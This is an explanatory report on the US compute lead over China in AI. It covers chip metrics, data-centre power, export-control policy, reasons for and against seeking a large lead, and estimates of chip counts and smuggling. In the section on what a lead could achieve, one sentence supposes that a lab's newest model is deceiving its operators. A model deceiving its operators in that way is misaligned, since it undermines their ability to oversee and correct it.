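# The US compute lead over China as a policy goal, and how permitting and electricity supply affect it

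## Chips, data centres and electricity: the basic quantities

Compute is the processing capacity available to train and run AI systems, and the US compute lead over China is the margin by which American capacity exceeds Chinese capacity. US policymakers want a large lead, so they have restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and are trying to speed up the construction of domestic data centres, the buildings where such chips run. According to *AI chips*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

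A compute lead is easiest to state as a ratio. A country with six units of compute leads a rival with two by three to one. Choosing the unit is harder. People who argue about the lead switch between chips, gigawatts and dollars, and converting one to another depends on a few definitions.

### What AI chips do, and why it takes so many

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure for combining them with an input. Nearly all of the computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built to draw images, are designed this way. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the specialised circuits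 that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, added in 2017. In one tick of the chip's clock, each circuit multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend are rival chips for the same arithmetic.

Speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). For example, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, according to the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*.

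Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, the chips run huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust its parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program.

Training takes many chips because it requires so much arithmetic. One H100 running at its full 8-bit speed would take about 8,000 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand H100s would take 29 days at full speed, or 73 days at 40% of it. The 40% figure is more realistic because chips stand idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among the leading systems in January 2019, the one with the most chips had 27,648. By March 2025 the largest system, xAI's Colossus, had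 200,000.

Producing a single answer with a finished model takes very little computation compared with training it, but a popular service has to produce answers for a great many people at once. The chips also need enough memory to hold the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one copy takes thirteen H100s.

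### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Ten thousand old chips and ten thousand new ones are very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Both speeds are "dense" ratings, which count every multiplication. Nvidia's chips also have a faster "sparse" mode, but it works only when at least half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern.

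Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is rated at about 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 0.315 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same ratio to convert 197,789 A100s into 62,363 H100e. Other chips are harder to convert. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) found published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. It found no published 8-bit speed for the newer 910C and assumed double the 16-bit speed.

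| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Source of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (made for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 | ChinaTalk |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | ChinaTalk |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | You and colleagues |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | ChinaTalk |
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 1.0 | *Hardware Assumptions and Units* |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 | Epoch AI |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | ChinaTalk |

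H100e compares chips' rated computing speeds but leaves out differences in memory, as two chips in the table show. The H200 has the same score as the H100, 1.0, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80 and can move data in and out of it about 40% faster. The H20 scores 0.15 because Nvidia cut its speed to comply with US export rules, but Nvidia also gave it unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference, where memory speed often limits performance.

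The unit also leaves out networking. Nvidia's H800, another chip for the Chinese market, counts as one H100e even though Nvidia slowed the chip-to-chip links that large training runs depend on. Nor does the unit account for software or utilisation (the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice).

These omissions matter more over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) therefore compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as speed. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's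 compute and ChinaTalk's estimate of China's are both in H100e, so the ratio between them is a fair guide to relative training capacity but a weaker guide to inference capacity.

Epoch AI counts chips in its totals once a supplier has delivered them, even if nobody has plugged them in yet.

### Power, energy and the grid

Power is the rate at which energy is generated or used, and one gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. A data centre that draws 1 GW continuously uses one gigawatt-hour of energy every hour and 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), over a year. A country's plants may generate plenty of energy over the year but still not supply enough power to meet demand on a hot August evening.

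A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most power it can produce under rated conditions. Its capacity factor is its actual output over a year divided by what it would have produced at full power all year. A 1 GW nuclear plant with a capacity factor of 90% generates 7.9 TWh a year, and a 1 GW solar farm at 25% generates 2.2 TWh, so the total nameplate capacity of different kinds of plant is a poor guide to how much electricity they generate.

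Reserve margin is the generating capacity a grid has beyond its expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. A grid with 115 GW of plants and a 100 GW peak has a margin of 15%. If data centres add 5 GW to the peak and nobody builds a plant, the margin falls to 9.5%. (Planners usually credit wind and solar with less than their nameplate capacity in this sum, since the wind may be still or the sun down at the peak.)

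A data centre's electricity demand can be stated as IT power or total facility power. IT power is the electricity that reaches the servers, network switches and storage. Total facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total power divided by IT power. For a site at full load, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a PUE of about 1.2 at the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. The largest site on that list in November 2026, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, it would need roughly 1,240 MW from its power supply. Two announced "gigawatt" sites are directly comparable only if both developers are quoting the same type of power.

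### From one chip to a gigawatt

Nvidia's current flagship system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a cabinet, or rack, that holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia lists it as in full production. The server maker Supermicro sells a ready-made data-centre design for it, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts (kW) per rack. The other figures are calculated from these, using Epoch AI's 14% for equipment outside the racks. That percentage is for Nvidia's previous generation, the GB200, and may be somewhat off for Rubin.

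| Step | Calculation | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rack's power | 227 kW ÷ 72 | 3.2 kW |
| Add switches and management computers outside the rack | × 1.14 | 3.6 kW |
| Add cooling and losses | × 1.2 to 1.4 | 4.3 to 5.0 kW |

A site with 1 GW of total power can therefore run about 200,000 to 230,000 Rubin GPUs. Supermicro's design supports the upper figure, fitting 1,152 GPUs into each 5 MW, or 4.3 kW per GPU. Operators can also use a lower power setting, which Hashrate Index, a trade publication, puts at about 190 kW per rack. That would raise the count to between 237,000 and 277,000 GPUs, though each would presumably work more slowly.

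Using only the chip's power rating would greatly underestimate how much electricity a data centre needs. For the GB200 generation, Epoch AI multiplies the GPU's rating by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by 1.4 for cooling and losses. The combined multiplier is 2.44, so more than half of the electricity goes to something other than the GPUs.

That one-gigawatt site would hold about 2 million H100e. Hashrate Index lists 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second per rack for training on 4-bit numbers. Halving that for 8-bit numbers and dividing by the rack's 72 GPUs gives roughly 9 H100e per GPU. The total is a rule-of-thumb estimate and could easily be off by a fifth. The same site would hold only about 700,000 H100s, which are rated at 700 watts each and need about twice that with overheads. Sites already in operation fall between these two figures. In a July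 2026 snapshot, Epoch AI put Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta at 769,000 H100e and 636 MW, or 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt. Leading chips have been doing about 40% more work per watt each year, so a country with newer chips gets more compute from the same power station.

A 1 GW site running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh of electricity. Real sites use less because their chips do not all run at maximum power all the time. At an average of 80% of full power, the site would use 7 TWh a year, about as much as the city of San Diego. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW if they all ran at full power at once, which is close to the peak demand of New York State.

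### From money to compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion pays for IT hardware, and the other $14 billion pays for the building, land, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment. Even with the funding in place, a buyer cannot immediately obtain everything the data centre needs.

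The supply chain for AI chips has few firms. Designers such as Nvidia send their designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC joins the chips to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that supplies data to their arithmetic units. Most HBM comes from three companies. The chips then need a data centre with heavy cooling and electrical equipment, which requires approval from local authorities and often from state or federal ones. The data centre also needs a grid connection, which the utility or grid operator has to study, approve and build in a process called interconnection. Some developers install generators on the site instead. There also has to be enough generating capacity on the grid to supply the data centre when demand peaks. A project's time to power is how long it waits for the electricity to run its chips.

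A developer can work on several of these at once, but none can replace another. If a company owns 230,000 Rubin GPUs, enough for a 1 GW site, but the utility can deliver only 400 MW, about 92,000 of the GPUs can run and the other 138,000 stay in storage. Buying more chips would add no compute, while another 100 MW would power 23,000 of the stored GPUs. If the site instead had the full 1 GW but only 92,000 GPUs, 600 MW would go unused, and a faster permit or a new power plant would add no compute until more chips arrived.

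A company short of power can partly work around the shortage by replacing old chips with more efficient ones or sending its chips to a site with spare electricity. Both take time and money, and in the meantime the scarcest input limits how much computing the company can do.

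## Deciding what the compute lead is for and how large it should be

Before 2022, the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies rather than seek the largest lead it could get, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). When the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, it withheld only some of the newest manufacturing equipment and singled out particular companies as security threats.

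On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the old "sliding scale" policy no longer suited conditions and that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. At a public briefing, officials tied the new rules to Sullivan's phrase, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

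The Bureau of Industry and Security gave narrower reasons in its official announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said China was using such chips and supercomputers to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Withholding a capability from an army is a different goal from staying as far ahead as possible. A government can in principle work out how many chips a weapons programme needs, but the goal of staying as far ahead as possible doesn't specify how large a lead is enough.

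President Trump's second administration also wants to dominate AI, but it is more willing to sell chips to China. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards," according to the official website for its July 2025 *AI Action Plan*. Defense One (2025) reported that the plan also calls for denying advanced compute to adversaries. Yet in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Phillips-Robins and Tan see this as a partial return to the older policy, since the administration reportedly plans to allow sales of chips about 18 months behind the best. In November 2026 the administration tightened one part of the rules by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits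 the government to spreading American technology worldwide while keeping sensitive technology from rivals.

### Two ways to widen the gap

Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a two-part strategy in which export controls restrict China's supply of compute while industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad expand America's. Sullivan's speech also covered both parts, and praised the CHIPS Act, which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research. In December 2026 Trump broke ground on an expansion of TSMC's Arizona site, according to the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026).

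Reducing China's compute and increasing America's can affect the lead very differently, depending on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute and China has one. Halving China's compute or doubling America's would raise the ratio from 10 to 20. But halving China's would widen the difference only from 9 units to 9.5, while doubling America's would widen it to 19. Someone who cares about the difference should therefore focus mostly on how fast the United States can build.

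Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argues that electricity increasingly limits how much of its chip supply the United States can use. Hsu goes further in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*. He thinks denying China individual chips no longer matters much strategically, and that data centres, power and speed of deployment will drive the next phase of the competition.

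### What a large lead could achieve

The most familiar reason for wanting more compute is that it makes better models. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, made this case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Frontier AI increasingly rewards scale, according to Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*. Written out, the argument is:

1. The more compute a developer uses for training, the more capable the model.
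2. The country with more compute can carry out larger training runs.
3. So that country will have the best models.

The second step is weak, because a training run depends on how much compute one developer can bring together. Harithas projected that China would have at least 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the scale of the leading American training runs when he wrote, would use about 2% of the Chinese total, and a million-chip cluster would use about a fifth. Harithas concludes that China can keep up for now if it concentrates its chips, but that this will get much harder if a single model needs millions of chips by 2030.

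Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), accepts that a country with much less compute can still train a competitive model. He argues that the lead matters for everything else that chips do. He compares compute to factory equipment, since a company with few production lines can make one excellent product but cannot make many products or try out many new ones.

One example is research, where labs find better methods by trying ideas, most of which presumably fail, and every trial takes compute. If researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on, a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many experiments of a given size, and its methods should improve faster. This is a reason for a national lead only if the labs can keep their discoveries secret for a while. Compute also attracts researchers. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America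 and China* that many Chinese engineers move to the United States partly because they will have more compute there.

Heim puts most weight on deployment. He asks readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees" who do the work of remote colleagues. If each one needs the same amount of compute, a country with ten times the available compute can employ ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself, and the gains build up over the years. The argument assumes that businesses have enough useful work for all these systems. It also assumes that the chips are running, so this reason for a lead depends more directly on permits and power than the others do.

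The military argument, by contrast, is mainly about how much compute China has. Its premises are that AI improves weapons, intelligence and hacking, and that China's armed forces can draw on the country's civilian chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that large numbers of older chips could also serve military systems and intelligence analysis. If so, the United States gains by limiting China's total compute, and building another American data centre does little to help.

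Timing matters more in cyber operations. Feith cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI hacking could become. A country that has such a model first can find and fix flaws in its own software before a rival can exploit them, and can attack the rival's systems before their flaws are fixed.

Another reason to want a compute lead is to sell abroad. American companies with compute to spare can serve foreign customers, who then pay them and build on American technology. Early 2025 provided some evidence for this. Downloads of an app from the Chinese lab DeepSeek surged, but the company had too little compute to serve all its new users and the app's growth soon stalled, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. But DeepSeek had published its model's parameters (making it an "open-weight" model), so American cloud companies could and did run it themselves. Bresnick (2026),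 in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. More American compute abroad therefore helps American chip and cloud companies more reliably than it helps American AI labs.

Finally, a lead could give the leading lab time for safety work. A leading lab that found its newest model was deceiving its operators would be more willing to stop and fix the problem if no rival were about to overtake it. This argument holds only if the lead is long enough for useful safety work and the leader uses the time for it.

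### Choosing a measure

These purposes call for different measures of the lead.

| Purpose | What matters most | Best measure |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Compute that one developer can use in one training run | Largest single cluster |
| Faster research | Experiments run, compared with the rival | Ratio |
| Wider deployment | Extra work that AI systems can do | Absolute difference |
| Military advantage | Compute available to China's armed forces | China's own total |
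| Cyber advantage | Who has a new capability first, and for how long | Months of model lead |
| Sales abroad | Capacity left over after serving customers at home | Absolute difference |
| Time for safety | How long a rival needs to catch up | Months of model lead |

The compute lead is measured as a ratio for research, which is a race to find things first, and as an absolute difference for deployment, which produces goods and services. If the United States had ten virtual employees and China had one, the ratio would be ten to one, but the nine extra workers would make no difference to the American economy, while nine million might.

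The ratio and the difference can also move in opposite directions, so an official could truthfully describe the same period as a success or a failure. If US compute grows from 10 units to 20 while China's grows from 1 to 3, the ratio falls from 10 to 6.7 but the difference rises from 9 to 17.

Dividing the logarithm of a compute ratio by the logarithm of the rival's yearly growth factor gives the lead in years. Wang puts the American compute advantage at roughly seven to one. If China's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found for the world's total, China would reach the present American level in about two years (ln 7 ÷ ln 2.6 ≈ 2.0). But Wang puts the lead in models at only six to nine months. Chinese labs are closer in models than in compute partly because they can concentrate chips on a few training runs. They also learn from published research and use distillation, training a model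 on the outputs of a better one.

Every measure also needs a rule about whose compute counts. Before the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could get as much as a quarter of their computing power by renting Nvidia chips abroad, most notably in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). Counting chips by location would leave that quarter out of China's total, raising a ten-to-one American lead to about thirteen to one. For deployment and military uses, counting by user makes more sense.

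Location matters more to a government that wants to be able to inspect data centres or shut them down. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of worldwide chip export rules issued in January 2025, would have required the big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the framework that May. Rostoum thinks decisions about where hundreds of thousands of advanced chips go now resemble negotiations over military bases more than ordinary export licensing.

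### The case against seeking a large lead

In early 2025 the research firm Rhodium Group picked out five assumptions behind American policy:

- Export controls will hold back China's chip production.
- Chinese AI companies will compete mainly in their home market.
- Other countries will come to depend on American chips, cloud services and models.
- American labs can protect their investments from imitators.
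- AI will need an enormous increase in electricity supply.

Rhodium found reasons to doubt all five, and several of the common objections to seeking a large lead start from one of these doubts.

One objection is that controls speed up the Chinese industry they are supposed to hold back. Companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gains revenue and experience. Rhodium cited reports that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, had raised the share of its AI chips that were usable from 20% to 40% in a year. Dutch and Japanese companies were still servicing the machines in Chinese factories.

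Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. Output figures support him so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, their combined computing power would be about 2% of that of Nvidia's output, down from 5% in 2025. The longer term is less certain. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Harithas warns that China might find a different technical route, as it did when it became a leader in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines.

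The objection applies mainly to controls on finished chips, which send customers to Huawei. Controls on chipmaking tools limit what Huawei can make for those customers, and Feith thinks they may matter most. But they take sales away from American toolmakers. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found export controls imposed significant costs on the firms whose technology they were meant to protect.

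Another objection is that better methods can replace chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, at about 4% of o1's price. Rhodium did not think this undermined the case for large amounts of compute. Better methods make every chip more valuable, and American labs can adopt them too and still have more chips.

That is a good reply if the goal is to stay ahead, but a poor one if the goal is to keep China from getting a particular capability. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about tenfold every nine months. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the compute could offer the same amount of AI service, at the same level of ability, about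 nine months later, though some of the fall presumably came from better chips, which China cannot always buy. A compute lead can delay China's military use of a given capability, but it probably cannot prevent it for long.

Rhodium's doubts about electricity also depend on how developers use compute. Training has favoured single sites with gigawatts of power, while inference can be spread over many smaller ones, so a lead in deployment may need fewer giant sites than a lead in training. Rhodium also reported that the American grid could take on up to 100 GW of new demand with little new generating capacity if data centres adjusted when they drew power.

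Some American officials oppose strict controls for a different reason. They argue that selling chips to China preserves American companies' market share and keeps Chinese developers using American technology. Feith answers that the goal should be to win the world market, including cloud services and models. Chips sold to China could help Chinese companies build better products and take those markets.

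Beijing's behaviour also weakens the case for selling. Feith reports that no H200s had reached China by April 2026, four months after Trump allowed the sales, and suggests that the Chinese government's resistance may be part of the reason. Wang likewise describes Beijing as determined to have Chinese labs buy domestic chips. The labs seem keen to buy American chips and have reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but the government can limit their purchases if it sees a danger in depending on American chips.

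Chinese officials describe AI less as a race for compute. Jin and colleagues report that at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, President Xi Jinping urged China and other countries to support open-source AI and cooperate on it. China's five-year plans make technological self-reliance a national priority, and the latest plan the paper examines also promotes open-source communities. Jin and colleagues, who include a scholar at a Beijing business school, connect the two goals because anyone can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, which makes China less dependent on foreign suppliers.

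They also found that developers in China copied open-source AI projects much more often around the dates of major US policy moves. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The timing fits their explanation, but the controls may not have caused the increase, since Chinese open-weight models were improving and spreading over the same years.

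Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concedes that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition were only about compute and a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). But it describes China as pursuing a different approach. Wang says China is explicitly focused on using AI in manufacturing. If that is right, China could do well by its own standards while far behind in compute. Chinese companies sound more worried than their government. According to Feith, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called their limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions.

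The short US lead in models raises another doubt about the policy. Heim predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models that year. In November 2026, Wang estimated the US lead at six to nine months, so parity either never came or did not last. Still, that is a modest lead given the large US advantage in compute. Heim argues that deployment matters more than having the best model. This is reasonable, but anyone who argues it can no longer justify the compute lead as a way to gain time for safety work or a head start in cyber operations, because both depend on how far ahead US models are.

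Seeking a large lead could also make AI more dangerous for everyone. A country that fears falling permanently behind has reason to hurry and to hide its work. Harithas expects China to conceal its progress, perhaps by putting computing clusters at industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would not stand out. He thinks the United States might learn of major Chinese advances a year or two late. An American lab that did not know how far ahead it was would find it hard to justify slowing down.

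Sullivan replied on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he wants the United States to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. He believes the Biden administration showed that this is possible. But avoiding conflict between governments would not by itself stop companies from rushing. That would require rules or agreements about how the labs develop and test their models.

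### How large a lead to aim for

Harithas warns that a policy without a clear measure of success tends to drift. Sullivan's goal of a lead "as large as possible" includes no estimate of how much a larger lead is worth, so policymakers cannot use it to weigh a larger lead against lost chip sales, higher electricity bills or friction with allies.

More recent proposals use numbers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments to China of each newly permitted chip to 50% of the number shipped to American customers. New sales within this cap could greatly reduce the overall US lead. If the United States had ten units of compute and China had one, and American buyers then added four units of a permitted chip while Chinese buyers added two, the ratio would fall from 10 to 4.7. In practice the ratio would fall less, because American companies are also buying newer chips that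 China cannot buy.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead set a target for the ratio of total US compute to China's, perhaps eight or nine to one, and allow sales only of chips about as good as those China can make in quantity. They chose a figure slightly below the present ratio to leave room for some sales. It is a compromise over trade and does not come from an estimate of how much compute the United States needs for research, deployment or anything else. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to permit exports only while the United States has at least ten times China's compute.

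A ratio target also needs a reliable count of China's chips. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. Moolenaar has proposed that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial analysis, and that one wrong estimate would affect a year's worth of orders for chips that last several years. Their estimate of the ratio in April 2026 was between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Moolenaar's rule would stop all sales at the low end of that range and allow them at the high end.

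## Measuring the present gap

Published estimates of the US compute lead over China range from about twofold to more than twentyfold, and one Chinese institute puts China ahead. The estimates differ mostly because people count different things. Some count the chips inside each country, and some count the chips that each country's companies own. Others count the power capacity of every data centre, including those with no AI chips.

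### Counting chips at the border

TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, so nearly every chip crosses a border on its way to a data centre, and customs officials record the shipment. Epoch AI's import explorer, released on 27 October 2026, uses these records to estimate where chips end up, then adds the chips that countries make for themselves. According to the resulting estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own production, which gives the United States a lead of about seven to one.

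Customs data have two weaknesses. They record dollars and units but not computing speed, and AI servers share a customs code with ordinary servers, so an analyst has to guess from the price which are which. Countries also record the same shipment differently. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the example of a chip made in Taiwan, shipped to Malaysia and then moved to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan because it goes by where the goods were made. The server imports that China reports from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports that Taiwan reports to China, so an estimate based on Taiwan's export records alone would badly undercount China's chips.

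A big advantage of Chinese import records is that they can include smuggled chips. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers presumably have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

### Counting chips by owner

Another method starts from chip companies' accounts. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have sold, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, more than four times as much as all Chinese companies together.

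Those five companies therefore led China by about thirteen to one, and the lead would be larger with other American owners such as xAI and CoreWeave. This is nearly twice the customs figure, for several reasons:

- An American company's data centre in Europe counts as American in the ownership data but as European in the customs data.
- The ownership data leave out smuggled chips.
- The Chinese total includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei only. ChinaTalk counted another nine Chinese designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, whose chips add up to about 200,000 H100e.

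Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses a chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they run on, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns that compute to the cloud companies they rent it from. It treats Chinese customers of foreign clouds the same way, so a chip that Oracle rents to ByteDance counts as American.

### Counting clusters and buildings

Before these estimates existed, the usual source was a 2025 survey of individual AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues. In their data, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance and China had 15%, a lead of five to one. Federal Reserve staff (2026) later compared the two countries using Epoch AI's cluster data. They treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because those figures include only systems that researchers could verify.

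China's true share was not necessarily above 15%, because researchers have missed American clusters too, and the calculated share depends on which country's clusters are easier to find. The survey is also out of date, since the world's compute has grown several-fold since March 2025. Lists of clusters are still the best evidence on the largest single sites. For example, Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

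SemiAnalysis estimates the gap by counting data centres instead of chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities run by over 60 operators and found more than 24 GW of capacity. The firm's comparable figure for the United States is 56 GW at the end of 2026, so the US lead in data-centre power is only about 2.3 to one. Earlier estimates of Chinese capacity varied by a factor of 15, partly because ByteDance, the biggest tenant, and several of the largest landlords are not publicly listed.

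This is probably the best count of Chinese data centres, but it is a poor measure of the compute lead because it includes buildings that host websites, bank records and ordinary cloud software. Many Chinese facilities also have high vacancy rates, and an empty hall with a 50 MW power supply adds 50 MW to the total but no compute. The count is a better guide to how many chips China could house if it had them.

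### The Chinese figures that put China ahead

Figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, put China ahead of the United States in AI computing power. CAICT divides computing into general-purpose, "intelligent" (AI) and supercomputing capacity, and estimates the totals by multiplying server shipments by average server performance. The average can hide large differences between chips. For example, a server with eight H20s has 15% of the rated speed of one with eight H100s. Server shipments may also be a poor guide to the number of chips that Google and Amazon design and install for their own use.

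China's official total for its own AI compute is much less surprising than the ranking. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the total at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second. The conversion depends on the precision of those operations:

- At 16 bits, the total is about 1.6 million H100e.
- At 8 bits, where an H100 is twice as fast, it is about 800,000 H100e.

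The larger figure, 1.6 million H100e, is slightly below ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China. So Chinese officials and American analysts roughly agree about how much compute China has, and must disagree about how much the United States has. China could be ahead only if all American companies together owned less than a third of what Google alone appears to own. Google's total is an estimate, but the low end of the 90% range for its TPUs alone is 3.1 million H100e. The CAICT ranking is therefore not credible as a measure of AI compute.

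### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't report their sales, so every figure for smuggled compute depends on a guess about how much investigators have missed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful estimate, which it calculates in two ways.

One estimate is based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Servers made by Supermicro account for 141,000 of these, and chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for 111,000. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false, then scales it up for undetected cases, assuming that investigators have found about a quarter of the trade. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

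The other calculation multiplies the number of vendors inside China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives 700,000 H100e. Blending the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

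The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI based its central estimate of that rate partly on research on tax evasion, where about 25% of cases are detected, and allowed for rates from 10% to 80%. Without the other adjustments, the 282,000 H100e in known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 at the highest rate and 2.8 million at the lowest.

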